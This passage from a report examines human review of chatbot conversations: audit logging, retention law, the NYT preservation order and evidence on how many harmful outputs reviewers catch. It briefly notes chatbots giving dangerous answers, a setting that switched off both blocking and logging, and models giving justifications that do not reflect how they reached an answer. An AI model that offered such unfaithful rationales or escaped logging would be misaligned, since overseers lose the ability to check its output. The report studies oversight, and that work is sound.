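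The privacy objection applies even if the police never come, because reviewers have already read the conversation. Al-Sibai reported public anger when OpenAI disclosed its review policy in August 2025, halfway through a long post about mental health. The company might have avoided some of that anger by telling users in the chat window, before they confided anything, when a person might read their conversations.

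AppSo warns that users who know about the policy may also stop confiding, and compares this risk with the dilemma psychotherapists face under the Tarasoff case. In that case, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Therapists usually know the patient and can ask more questions before they break confidentiality, whereas a reviewer at a chatbot company has only the text and perhaps a few minutes to decide.

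No one knows how many users stop mentioning suicidal plans, but even a small share could matter. If 5% of the 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week stopped mentioning it, 90,000 fewer people a week would receive a helpline number or a supportive reply. Police referrals for self-harm would have to save many lives to make up for that. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep the police out of most self-harm cases. It is a weaker argument for not telling the police about threats against other people, because the possible victim never agreed to the risk and may have no other warning.

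It seems sensible to set a lower threshold for giving a threat a second human review than for calling the police. If a user writes about a shooting for several days but names no target, the case could go to a specialist within the hour. The specialist could read earlier conversations, consult an outside expert on violence, and set a date to reconsider the case. If OpenAI had kept the Tumbler Ridge file open in this way, someone might have reconsidered the decision in the months before the attack.

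## What to record in activity logs, and for how long

A court or regulator may ask a provider months later why it corrected an answer, closed an account or decided not to call the police. The provider can answer from its activity log only if the log records every step from the user's question to the moment the response took effect.

### One flagged conversation from start to finish

Suppose the heart patient checks the leaflet in the medicine box, finds that it forbids a second dose, and reports the chatbot's answer. A useful log of this invented case might contain the following entries:

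| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12:04 | The user asks about a second dose | Conversation and message numbers, language |
| 03:12:09 | The chatbot finishes its answer | Versions of the model, system instructions and filters |
| 03:12:10 | The output classifier scores the answer | Classifier version, score of 0.11, flagging threshold of 0.60 |
| 03:20:31 | The user reports the answer | Category and comment |
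| 03:20:33 | The case joins the urgent queue | The rule that gave it priority |
| 03:31:47 | Reviewer 0417 opens the case | Messages and scores on the screen, actions available |
| 03:36:20 | The reviewer judges the answer dangerous | Verdict, policy applied, reason |
| 03:36:52 | A correction appears in the user's chat | Text of the correction, confirmation from the user's app |
| 03:38:10 | The shift leader orders a block on questions about repeating a dose | Staff number, scope of the block, time it expires |
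| 03:49:05 | The last server applies the block | Result of a test question |

Detection took 8 minutes 22 seconds, from when the service gave the answer to when the user reported it. The decision took another 15 minutes 49 seconds, including more than 11 minutes waiting for a reviewer. The correction then took effect in 32 seconds. Other users remained at risk for longer, because the block took almost 11 minutes to reach every server after the shift leader ordered it.

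This patient waited nearly 25 minutes for the correction. The provider could also truthfully give the response time as 16 minutes, counting from the user's report, or 5 minutes, counting from when the reviewer opened the case.

Some of these details are easy to leave out. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic replies to old instructions rather than a new model, so its engineers could not have found the fault from the model version alone. Checks that found nothing are also worth logging. Without the score of 0.11, an investigator couldn't tell whether the classifier had underrated the answer or had never run. The machines also need synchronised clocks, or the log may place the user's report before the answer.

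### Why an approval and a time stamp prove little

An entry such as "approved, 03:36:20, reviewer 0417" proves only that somebody using that account pressed a button, possibly without reading any of the conversation.

Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to show that the override happened, but not what the clinician saw or which model version made the recommendation. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts, including whether the clinician could still intervene, exist only at the moment of the override, so a system has to record them then. Both posted as individual users of a forum hosted by the European Commission, and their posts are not official guidance. The same point applies to chatbots. If a provider redesigns its review screen in May, it can't reconstruct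 in November what a reviewer saw in March unless it saved that information at the time.

For each case, the review tool could therefore record which messages it displayed, whether the reviewer scrolled as far as the dangerous one, and whether the classifier's score was visible. It could also record which actions were available to the reviewer. In the example, reviewer 0417 could send a correction but needed the shift leader to block a topic. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly rejects an organisation chart as proof of oversight, and asks for a named reviewer, their authority, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route.

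Time stamps can reveal rushed reviews, but a longer review isn't necessarily a careful one. In the example, the reviewer may have spent the four and a half minutes reading carefully, or may have opened the case and left the desk. A seeded test is a better way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention.

Another participant in the forum, Mototsugu Shiraki, proposed recording what the person making a decision was trying to protect and why they decided as they did. This would be valuable after a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the dispute is about why OpenAI didn't call the police. But if typing a reason added 30 seconds to every three-minute case, the example service would need 175 reviewers instead of 150. Requiring reasons only in serious cases, and when a reviewer overrules the software, would take much less of reviewers' time. Having an AI model write the reasons afterwards would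 take even less, but its account would only be a guess at what the reviewer had been thinking.

### Legal minimums

| Rule | Who must keep logs | What the logs cover | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates automatically | Six months |
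| China's Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Network operators | Network operation and cybersecurity incidents | Six months |
| GB/T 45654-2025, clause 6.7(b) | Providers of models that run on users' devices | Safety logs | None stated |

The EU's logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't cover ordinary chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists the exact details to record only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a job interview chatbot's log to name the recruiter who checked a score, though an employer would need that name to show that someone had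 checked it.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a provider only has to keep the logs under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the deployer's duty in the same way. If an interview chatbot runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold only the final scores. The contract should specify which logs each company keeps, because otherwise each may assume the other has them.

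Article 23 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) is mainly about keeping networks secure, so a log of server faults and attempted attacks might satisfy it without recording what reviewers did. China's rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated and AI-edited content, also require logs. In the translation from CYRILLA, that provision refers to other laws and doesn't set its own retention period.

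For models on phones and laptops, GB/T 45654-2025 requires a way to upload the safety logs when the device is online or to export them from the device. Assessors check that these functions exist, according to CSET's translation, but the standard doesn't require the provider to collect the logs regularly. If a user loses a phone that has never uploaded its log, the evidence is lost too. For services in general, assessors also look for monitoring logs or records, and for records showing that monitoring led to safer or better output.

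Six months can be too short a retention period. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, at least eight months after the company banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. If OpenAI had kept its record of that decision for only six months, the record would have expired before the lawsuit unless someone had put a hold on it.

### System logs and conversation text

None of these provisions expressly requires a provider to keep every conversation in full. A system log can consist of times, version numbers, scores, staff numbers and actions, without any of the words the user or the chatbot wrote. Such a log is enough to measure response times and find out which users received answers from a faulty version, but not to tell whether a particular answer was dangerous.

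A sensible compromise is to keep system logs for all conversations, and to keep the text of flagged conversations longer than the text of the others. In the example with 10 million conversations a day, about 10,900 are flagged. Keeping them all for two years would mean storing about 8 million conversations, which is less than one day's traffic. More than nine in ten would be false alarms, and the provider could delete most of these after a month or two, keeping a random sample to check whether reviewers had dismissed them correctly. If reviewers recognised every harmful conversation, roughly 660,000 conversations would remain, plus the sample.

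This arrangement does not keep full records of unflagged cases. If the heart patient never reports the answer and a relative complains a year later, the provider may have only a low classifier score and a version number. If it still has that version of the model, it could ask the same question again, but the answer may be different.

System logs can also be sensitive, even when they contain none of the user's writing. An entry that links an account to a self-harm score of 0.94 reveals a lot about the user.

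### Protecting logs from changes and from curious staff

The people with the strongest motive to alter a log often work for the provider. A manager might want to change the 03:31:47 entry to 03:21:47 to hide a ten-minute wait. One protection is storage that lets software add entries but not edit or delete them before they expire. Staff then have to correct mistakes by adding a new entry.

A second protection is to link the entries. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, computed from that entry's exact contents. If the manager changes the time, the altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An administrator with full control could recalculate all the later fingerprints. The provider should therefore regularly send the latest one to someone outside the company, such as an auditor, whose copy the administrator can't change.

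Neither method helps if an entry was false from the start or if the software never logged the event. In Anthropic's contractor chats, for example, one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. An alarm that sounds when a busy system stops producing entries would catch some of these failures. Article 23 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators to prevent tampering with network data and mentions backups and encryption, but it doesn't describe how to protect a log.

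The provider also needs to limit access to conversations. Most reviewers need to see only the cases assigned to them, and they can usually judge a conversation without the user's name or email address. The provider should log every time an employee opens, searches for or exports a conversation, including when engineers bypass the review tool by reading the database directly. Someone outside the review team has to check these entries for unusual activity, such as a reviewer looking up a former partner.

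Logging at this level of detail also puts reviewers under surveillance. Managers could use a record of every scroll and pause to punish slow readers, which would encourage reviewers to rush and make review worse. Identifying reviewers by staff number in the logs and storing the list of names separately reduces that risk, provided managers can't look up a name without stating a reason.

### When privacy limits what a provider can keep

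Under the EU data protection principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A related principle limits how long it may keep that data. The six-month minimum in the AI Act doesn't override these limits, because Articles 19 and 26 both make an exception where data protection law provides otherwise. A provider therefore can't cite the Act as a reason to store every conversation for six months.

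Providers also make their own promises about deletion. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company permanently deletes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. A user ashamed of a conversation about suicide may delete it the same night, leaving reviewers at most a few weeks to find it.

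Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps nothing. OpenAI, for example, never logs prompts or responses for customers with its zero data retention option. A clinic might insist on this to protect its patients. OpenAI's reviewers can't read the clinic's conversations afterwards, so the clinic has to keep its own log and have its own staff review it. The clinic and OpenAI could also agree to keep only times, versions and classifier scores.

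Encryption can have a similar effect. A model can't answer a question that stays encrypted, so an encrypted chatbot has to run on the user's device or in a sealed part of a server where the provider's staff can't see the text. A classifier can run there too, and could block an answer or show a helpline number without a reviewer. Reviewers would normally see the text only if the user attached it to a report. That could work for the heart patient, but someone planning an attack has no reason to report the conversation.

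### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

For several months in 2025, a court required OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023 and, along with other newspapers, wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of that output. She asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and it did not commit to doing so.

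On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI (2025) asked her the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". She left the order in place, and District Judge Sidney Stein did the same in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

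The order covered free accounts, most individual and small-team subscriptions, and many businesses that used the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the data separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and audited that team's use of it.

*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

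The newspapers also wanted to read conversations. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The court settled on a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for relevant chats and hand over only those, but Wang rejected this and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties use the material. But someone who describes their job, town and illness may still be recognisable after their name is removed.

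In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions request.

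The case was about copyright, but a court could make a similar order in a lawsuit over a suicide or an attack. A provider should therefore be able to put selected records on hold without suspending deletion for everyone, and its privacy policy should tell users that a court can delay deletion. The order also gives providers a reason to log less, since OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention. But a provider may need conversations for its own defence, as OpenAI did in the Raine case when it cited ChatGPT's advice to seek help.

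## How many harmful outputs human reviewers catch

In the studies closest to this work, the share of problems people caught ranged from a third, for doctors checking medical messages drafted by an AI model, to nearly all, for professional moderators looking for things like alcohol and violence in short videos. With a range this wide, a provider can't know its own reviewers' catch rate without measuring it.

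Providers publish figures such as bans, successful appeals and police referrals, which mostly describe cases in which somebody acted. To calculate a reviewer catch rate, an outsider would also need to know how many harmful conversations the reviewers opened and wrongly dismissed.

### People and software on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety: deciding whether an advertiser would object to appearing next to a video. The reviewers and models looked for three categories of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. They judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The table gives the results for the reviewers and three of the models.

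| Who judged | Risky videos caught | Precision | Cost for all the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 97% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 92% | $25 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash caught as many risky videos as the reviewers for about 6% of the cost, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the gap may be smaller now.

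Some of the models' mistakes came from missing context. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two thought that a lawn care company calling itself a "grass dealer" sold cannabis or something similar. Human reviewers made different mistakes, such as passing a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that all six models classified correctly.

The 97% is probably too high for a chatbot's review queue. About 55% of the videos were risky, but only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful in the example with 10 million conversations a day. It is also easier to see a bottle of beer than to recognise bad medical advice. A senior colleague measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their finished work, and may have let some mistakes stand. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand safety company with a commercial interest in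 the subject.

### Whether experts agree on what is harmful

Measuring the share of harmful conversations that reviewers catch requires knowing which conversations are harmful. This is fairly easy to judge when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, but experts often disagree about how it should talk to someone in distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious mental health situations. Pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. If every answer had one correct verdict, and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would have been right about 82–87% of the time. That range covers good and bad answers together, so it doesn't measure the share of bad answers they would catch. It suggests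 that a reviewer with less training would struggle to exceed 80% accuracy on such cases.

Percentages of agreement can also overstate how consistent verdicts are. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues, and their verdicts matched an AI judge's 87% and 80% of the time. But two people who each call 90% of the dialogues harmful would be expected to agree on 82% of them even if they chose at random. After a correction for chance, agreement was only 0.33 and 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison also left out the nine or ten dialogues on which each expert gave a neutral verdict, whereas a reviewer in a live queue has to decide the hard cases too.

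Two studies from 2026 used similar corrections and reached almost opposite results. In one, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, but their reliability on the eight qualities they rated was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety above all, another wanted the chatbot to keep the person engaged, and the third focused on culture. These differences were consistent, so averaging more ratings from the same people would not have removed them.

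*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, with a reliability of 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 75% of the judgements. An AI judge using the same rubric scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus.

The studies' methods probably explain much of the difference. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians a 30-item form that asked about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians practised together first and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also worked for the same company, Spring Health. Jafari and colleagues asked for ratings on five-point scales, which a psychiatrist's own philosophy can influence more.

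A provider can therefore make its reviewers more consistent by asking them about specific behaviour, but this takes time. The simulated conversations could be up to 4,000 words long, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At 16 minutes per case, the team in the example would need 800 people instead of 150.

Clinicians in a well-run review team might agree on who is in danger and still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

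The labels that researchers treat as correct can have a similar weakness. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained person labelled 2,123 conversations with companion chatbots. These labels agreed moderately with those of six AI models, at 0.59. The person then revised the labels after seeing the models' verdicts. This may have corrected some slips, but it may also have replaced sound human judgements with the models' mistakes. A provider that measures its reviewers against known answers should settle those answers before anyone sees the software's verdicts.

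### Rare harm is easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

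Habit may be part of the reason. Someone who has correctly answered "nothing here" fifty times in a row starts to give that answer sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers sometimes miss a target because they respond too fast. If reviewers do the same, giving them a few seconds to take back their last verdict would help.

Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers during their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a batch where it was common. This is closer to a review queue than the baggage task is, because the readers were professionals. But they were searching images, while a chatbot reviewer reads text, often with the suspicious message highlighted, so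 the percentages may be different.

Harm is rare enough in the example queue, at 8%, for the effect to matter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one case in ten contains one. Without the classifier, though, reviewers would see only one harmful conversation in every 10,000. Software makes a much smaller difference in breast screening. Wolfe wrote in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if software removed half of the mammograms, the share with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Reviewers who read random samples of unflagged conversations don't have a classifier to raise the share of harmful ones, so they are probably the most likely to miss harm in what they read.

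Reviewers can miss an uncommon kind of harm even when their queue contains plenty of other harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reads 120 cases per shift would see a harm that rare less than once a week. They might reliably recognise threats and self-harm but miss a wrong dose.

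*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of cases in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, which also led to more false alarms. A provider could try this by starting each shift with a short practice set full of harmful conversations. Interest in the work also seems to help, judging by the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, though reviewers may lose interest after reading thousands of harmless chats.

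### When reviewers see the machine's verdict first

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how much a wrong suggestion from software affects an expert. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

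| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these numbers don't transfer directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. But later studies found similar effects. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

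An AI tool's false reassurance may harm reviewers' accuracy more than its false alarms do. In a British study from July 2026, ten readers assessed 60 mammogram cases alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when reading alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but only 39% when using the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely with the tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. When the tool marked a healthy breast as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared the case more often than they had when reading alone.

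Every case in a chatbot's review queue has been flagged, and more than nine in ten flags are false. Reviewers soon learn this, so they may be more inclined to dismiss a correct flag than to confirm a wrong one. The British result matters more when reviewers check conversations that the software has cleared. In the invented log, the classifier gave the answer about heart medicine a low score, and a reviewer who saw that score before reading the answer might well have agreed with it. The simplest protection is to hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

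Software that is usually right can still make reviewers more accurate overall. In a study of 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support than without it, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But a provider can't tell from average accuracy how its reviewers perform when the software is wrong, which is when it most needs them.

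### Fluent answers hide errors

Chatbots usually write well whether or not they are right, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read, as Naito points out. An editor might once have taken an awkward sentence or a spelling mistake as a sign that the writer was careless, but a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine has the same calm tone and tidy layout as a correct one.

The best evidence comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, whose task resembled the heart-medicine case. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four. epocrates, a medical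 reference service, adds that the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy.

These doctors were better placed to catch errors than most chatbot reviewers. They had the right expertise, they saw each reply before the patient did, and errors were frequent, appearing in more than one draft in five. A reviewer without medical training would probably do worse. However, the study was small, with only four faulty drafts, and doctors may take more care when a real patient is waiting. It also didn't compare fluent drafts with clumsy ones, so it can't show how many errors the doctors missed because the writing was fluent rather than because they were busy or trusted the software.

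Omissions are especially hard to catch. A reviewer can check the sentence "you can take another tablet" against the medicine's leaflet, but nothing on the screen prompts them to notice that the chatbot never asked about kidney disease. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, makes the same point about doctors who edit those notes. For the highest-risk subjects, a provider could give reviewers a short list of what a safe answer must contain.

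Relins and Birks point out that a chatbot asked to justify its answer can produce a convincing rationale that doesn't reflect how it reached that answer. So a reviewer who doubts a dose in the answer should check it against another source instead of asking the same model to explain.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that there is a lack of evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. Experiments suggest that people often can't judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that they make new mistakes when they override it. A government may then cite human oversight to justify using an unreliable algorithm, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

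Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case. Green wrote about decisions such as welfare and bail rather than chatbots, but a provider that promises "human oversight" without measuring how well its reviewers perform is open to the same objection.

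*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to reduce performance in tasks that required a decision and improve it in tasks that involved creating something.

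The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI advice 69%. People with advice did worse than the AI alone because they couldn't tell when to overrule it. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. So a provider should use reviewers for judgements they make better than its software, and be wary of using them where the software is better.

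Reviewing flagged conversations differs from these experiments because the automatic alternative to a reviewer is poor. In the example, software that acted on every flag would be wrong more than nine times in ten, so even a mediocre reviewer can spare thousands of innocent users from a ban or a visit from the police.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply to Green is that trained reviewers do better. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians show that training and feedback can at least make people consistent, but the evidence on training in AI alone is less reassuring. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice while diagnosing six invented patients. Doctors who received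 sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the danger a "fluency trap". The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

Better interfaces also help a little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors saw AI advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Those who also saw the AI's accuracy in earlier tests and a traffic light for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The light combined ratings from three other AI models, so it would presumably show green if all three shared the mistake. In an RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests similar measures,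 including showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Naito cautions that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful cases and make independent mistakes, together they catch 96%. They need to work separately, though, since the pairs in Wolfe's experiments searched together and found no more than individuals did. When harm is rare, the first reviewer dismisses most of the queue, so having a second reviewer recheck every dismissal would almost double the work and increase the team from 150 to nearly 290. Rechecking only the dismissed cases with high scores or severe possible harm would take much less work.

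A second review catches less when both reviewers make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose the first reviewer misses 180 harmful conversations, and half of them contain medical errors that nobody on the team would recognise. A second reviewer would then find 80% of the other 90, or 72, instead of 80% of all 180, or 144. A pharmacist who works two hours a day might find more of the medical errors than a second general reviewer.

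The most convincing counterargument comes from tasks in which people know something the software doesn't. *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain, and because most notes have errors, reviewers stay used to finding them. A chatbot reviewer sometimes has a similar advantage, such as knowing local slang or being able to read a user's earlier conversations when the classifier saw only one message. Reviewers lose that advantage if the review tool shows them only that message.

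These replies are stronger against the claim that people can't do the job than against Green's demand for evidence. Each remedy works in some setting, but the gains were often modest, and none of the studies tested it on reviewers of chatbot conversations.

### From 1,000 harmful conversations to 720

In the example, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 seriously harmful conversations each day. If reviewers read every flagged case and recognise 80% of the harmful ones, the number they identify is

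$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 720$$

The classifier misses 100 of the other 280, and reviewers open the remaining 180 but dismiss them. If reviewers also wrongly judge 2% of the 10,000 harmless cases to be harmful, the same rate as the video moderators, that adds 200 false positives. More than one in five of their 920 "harmful" verdicts would then be wrong, even though both error rates look respectable.

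The 80% is an assumption. The next table shows what would happen if the reviewers performed as people did in the studies instead.

| Reviewer catch rate | Source of the figure | Identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Professional moderators with short videos | 873 | 127 |
| 80% | Assumption | 720 | 280 |
| 70% | Volunteers searching bags when 1% contain a target | 630 | 370 |
| 39% | Mammogram readers when the AI tool missed the cancer | 351 | 649 |
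| 33% | Doctors checking AI drafts | 300 | 700 |

A general review team probably falls in the upper half of the table for obvious threats and near the bottom for expert subjects such as medicine. A single catch rate for the whole queue would hide this difference. The classifier's 90% recall is also an assumption and would vary by subject. If the classifier flags only half the cases of a particular harm, even perfect reviewers would catch at most 500 of every 1,000.

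All of these figures also apply only if the team reads the entire queue. If it can read only the 2,700 highest-scoring cases, 700 of which are harmful, it will catch 560 at an 80% catch rate.

The two stages also affect each other. In the example, lowering the classifier's threshold raises the number of harmful conversations in the queue from 900 to 970 but cuts their share of the queue from 8% to 1%. If the reviewers' catch rate then falls from 80% to 70% because harmful conversations are rarer, they identify 679 instead of 720, even though the provider needs about nine times as many reviewers for the longer queue.

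### Identifying harm and preventing it

The user has usually read the answer by the time a reviewer identifies one of the 720 conversations. The heart patient in the invented log waited nearly 25 minutes for a correction. If the patient had taken the tablet at once, the correction would have come too late to prevent the harm.

How much harm review prevents depends on how quickly the harm happens. Suppose that in 300 of the 720 cases the user can still be helped, because they are making a plan or coming to believe something false over several days. If the provider reaches half of those users in time, review directly protects 150 of the original 1,000. A provider that reported only the 720 would be truthful, but many readers would think that 720 people had avoided harm.

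Software can prevent more harm by holding back an answer before the user sees it. At the high threshold in the example, it would hold 700 harmful conversations and about 2,000 harmless ones, and reviewers would release the ones they judged harmless. A mistake matters more here, because a reviewer who misses the harm sends it to the user. With an 80% catch rate, reviewers would release 140 of the 700 harmful conversations. A provider could hold a severe case until two people agree to release it, but users who did nothing wrong would wait longer.

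If many users are getting the same bad answer, identifying one case late can still protect other people. When each case has a 72% chance of being flagged and recognised, the chance that the first three are all missed is about 2%. Even at a 30% chance per case, the provider would probably learn of the fault within the first ten cases. It could then block the topic or roll back the model before thousands more people saw the answer.

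That calculation treats each case as an independent chance to catch the problem, which is reasonable if reviewers miss cases because they are tired or distracted, but not if they don't know enough to recognize the harm. If nobody on the team knows that a second dose of the heart medicine can kill, they will dismiss the tenth case for the same reason as the first.

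## Testing whether review and intervention work

A review team in China can pass an official assessment without anyone measuring how much harm it catches. Measuring that requires other tests, most of which a provider can run itself.

### What assessors check under GB/T 45654-2025

Appendix B of the national standard suggests how to assess each requirement. For monitoring staff, the translation by CSET lists four steps:

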